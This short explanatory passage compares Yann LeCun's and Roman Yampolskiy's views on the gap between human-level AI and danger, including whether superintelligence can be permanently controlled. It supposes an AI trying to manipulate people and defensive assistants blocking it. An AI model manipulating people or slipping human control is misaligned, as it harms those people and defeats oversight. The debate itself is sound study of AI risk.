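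LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree mostly about the length of the gap between human-level AI and the danger. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and breakthroughs to spread quickly, so that nobody gains a lasting lead. People would have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tried to manipulate them, and these would block its messages as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require the most complex software ever written to run without errors for a hundred years or more, and that a fatal error would leave nobody to correct it. Koçak and colleagues, who compare the two positions in detail, trace much of the disagreement to whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace. LeCun's assistants could spread if the gap lasted ten years, but if it lasted three months, people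 would have only the defences they already had.
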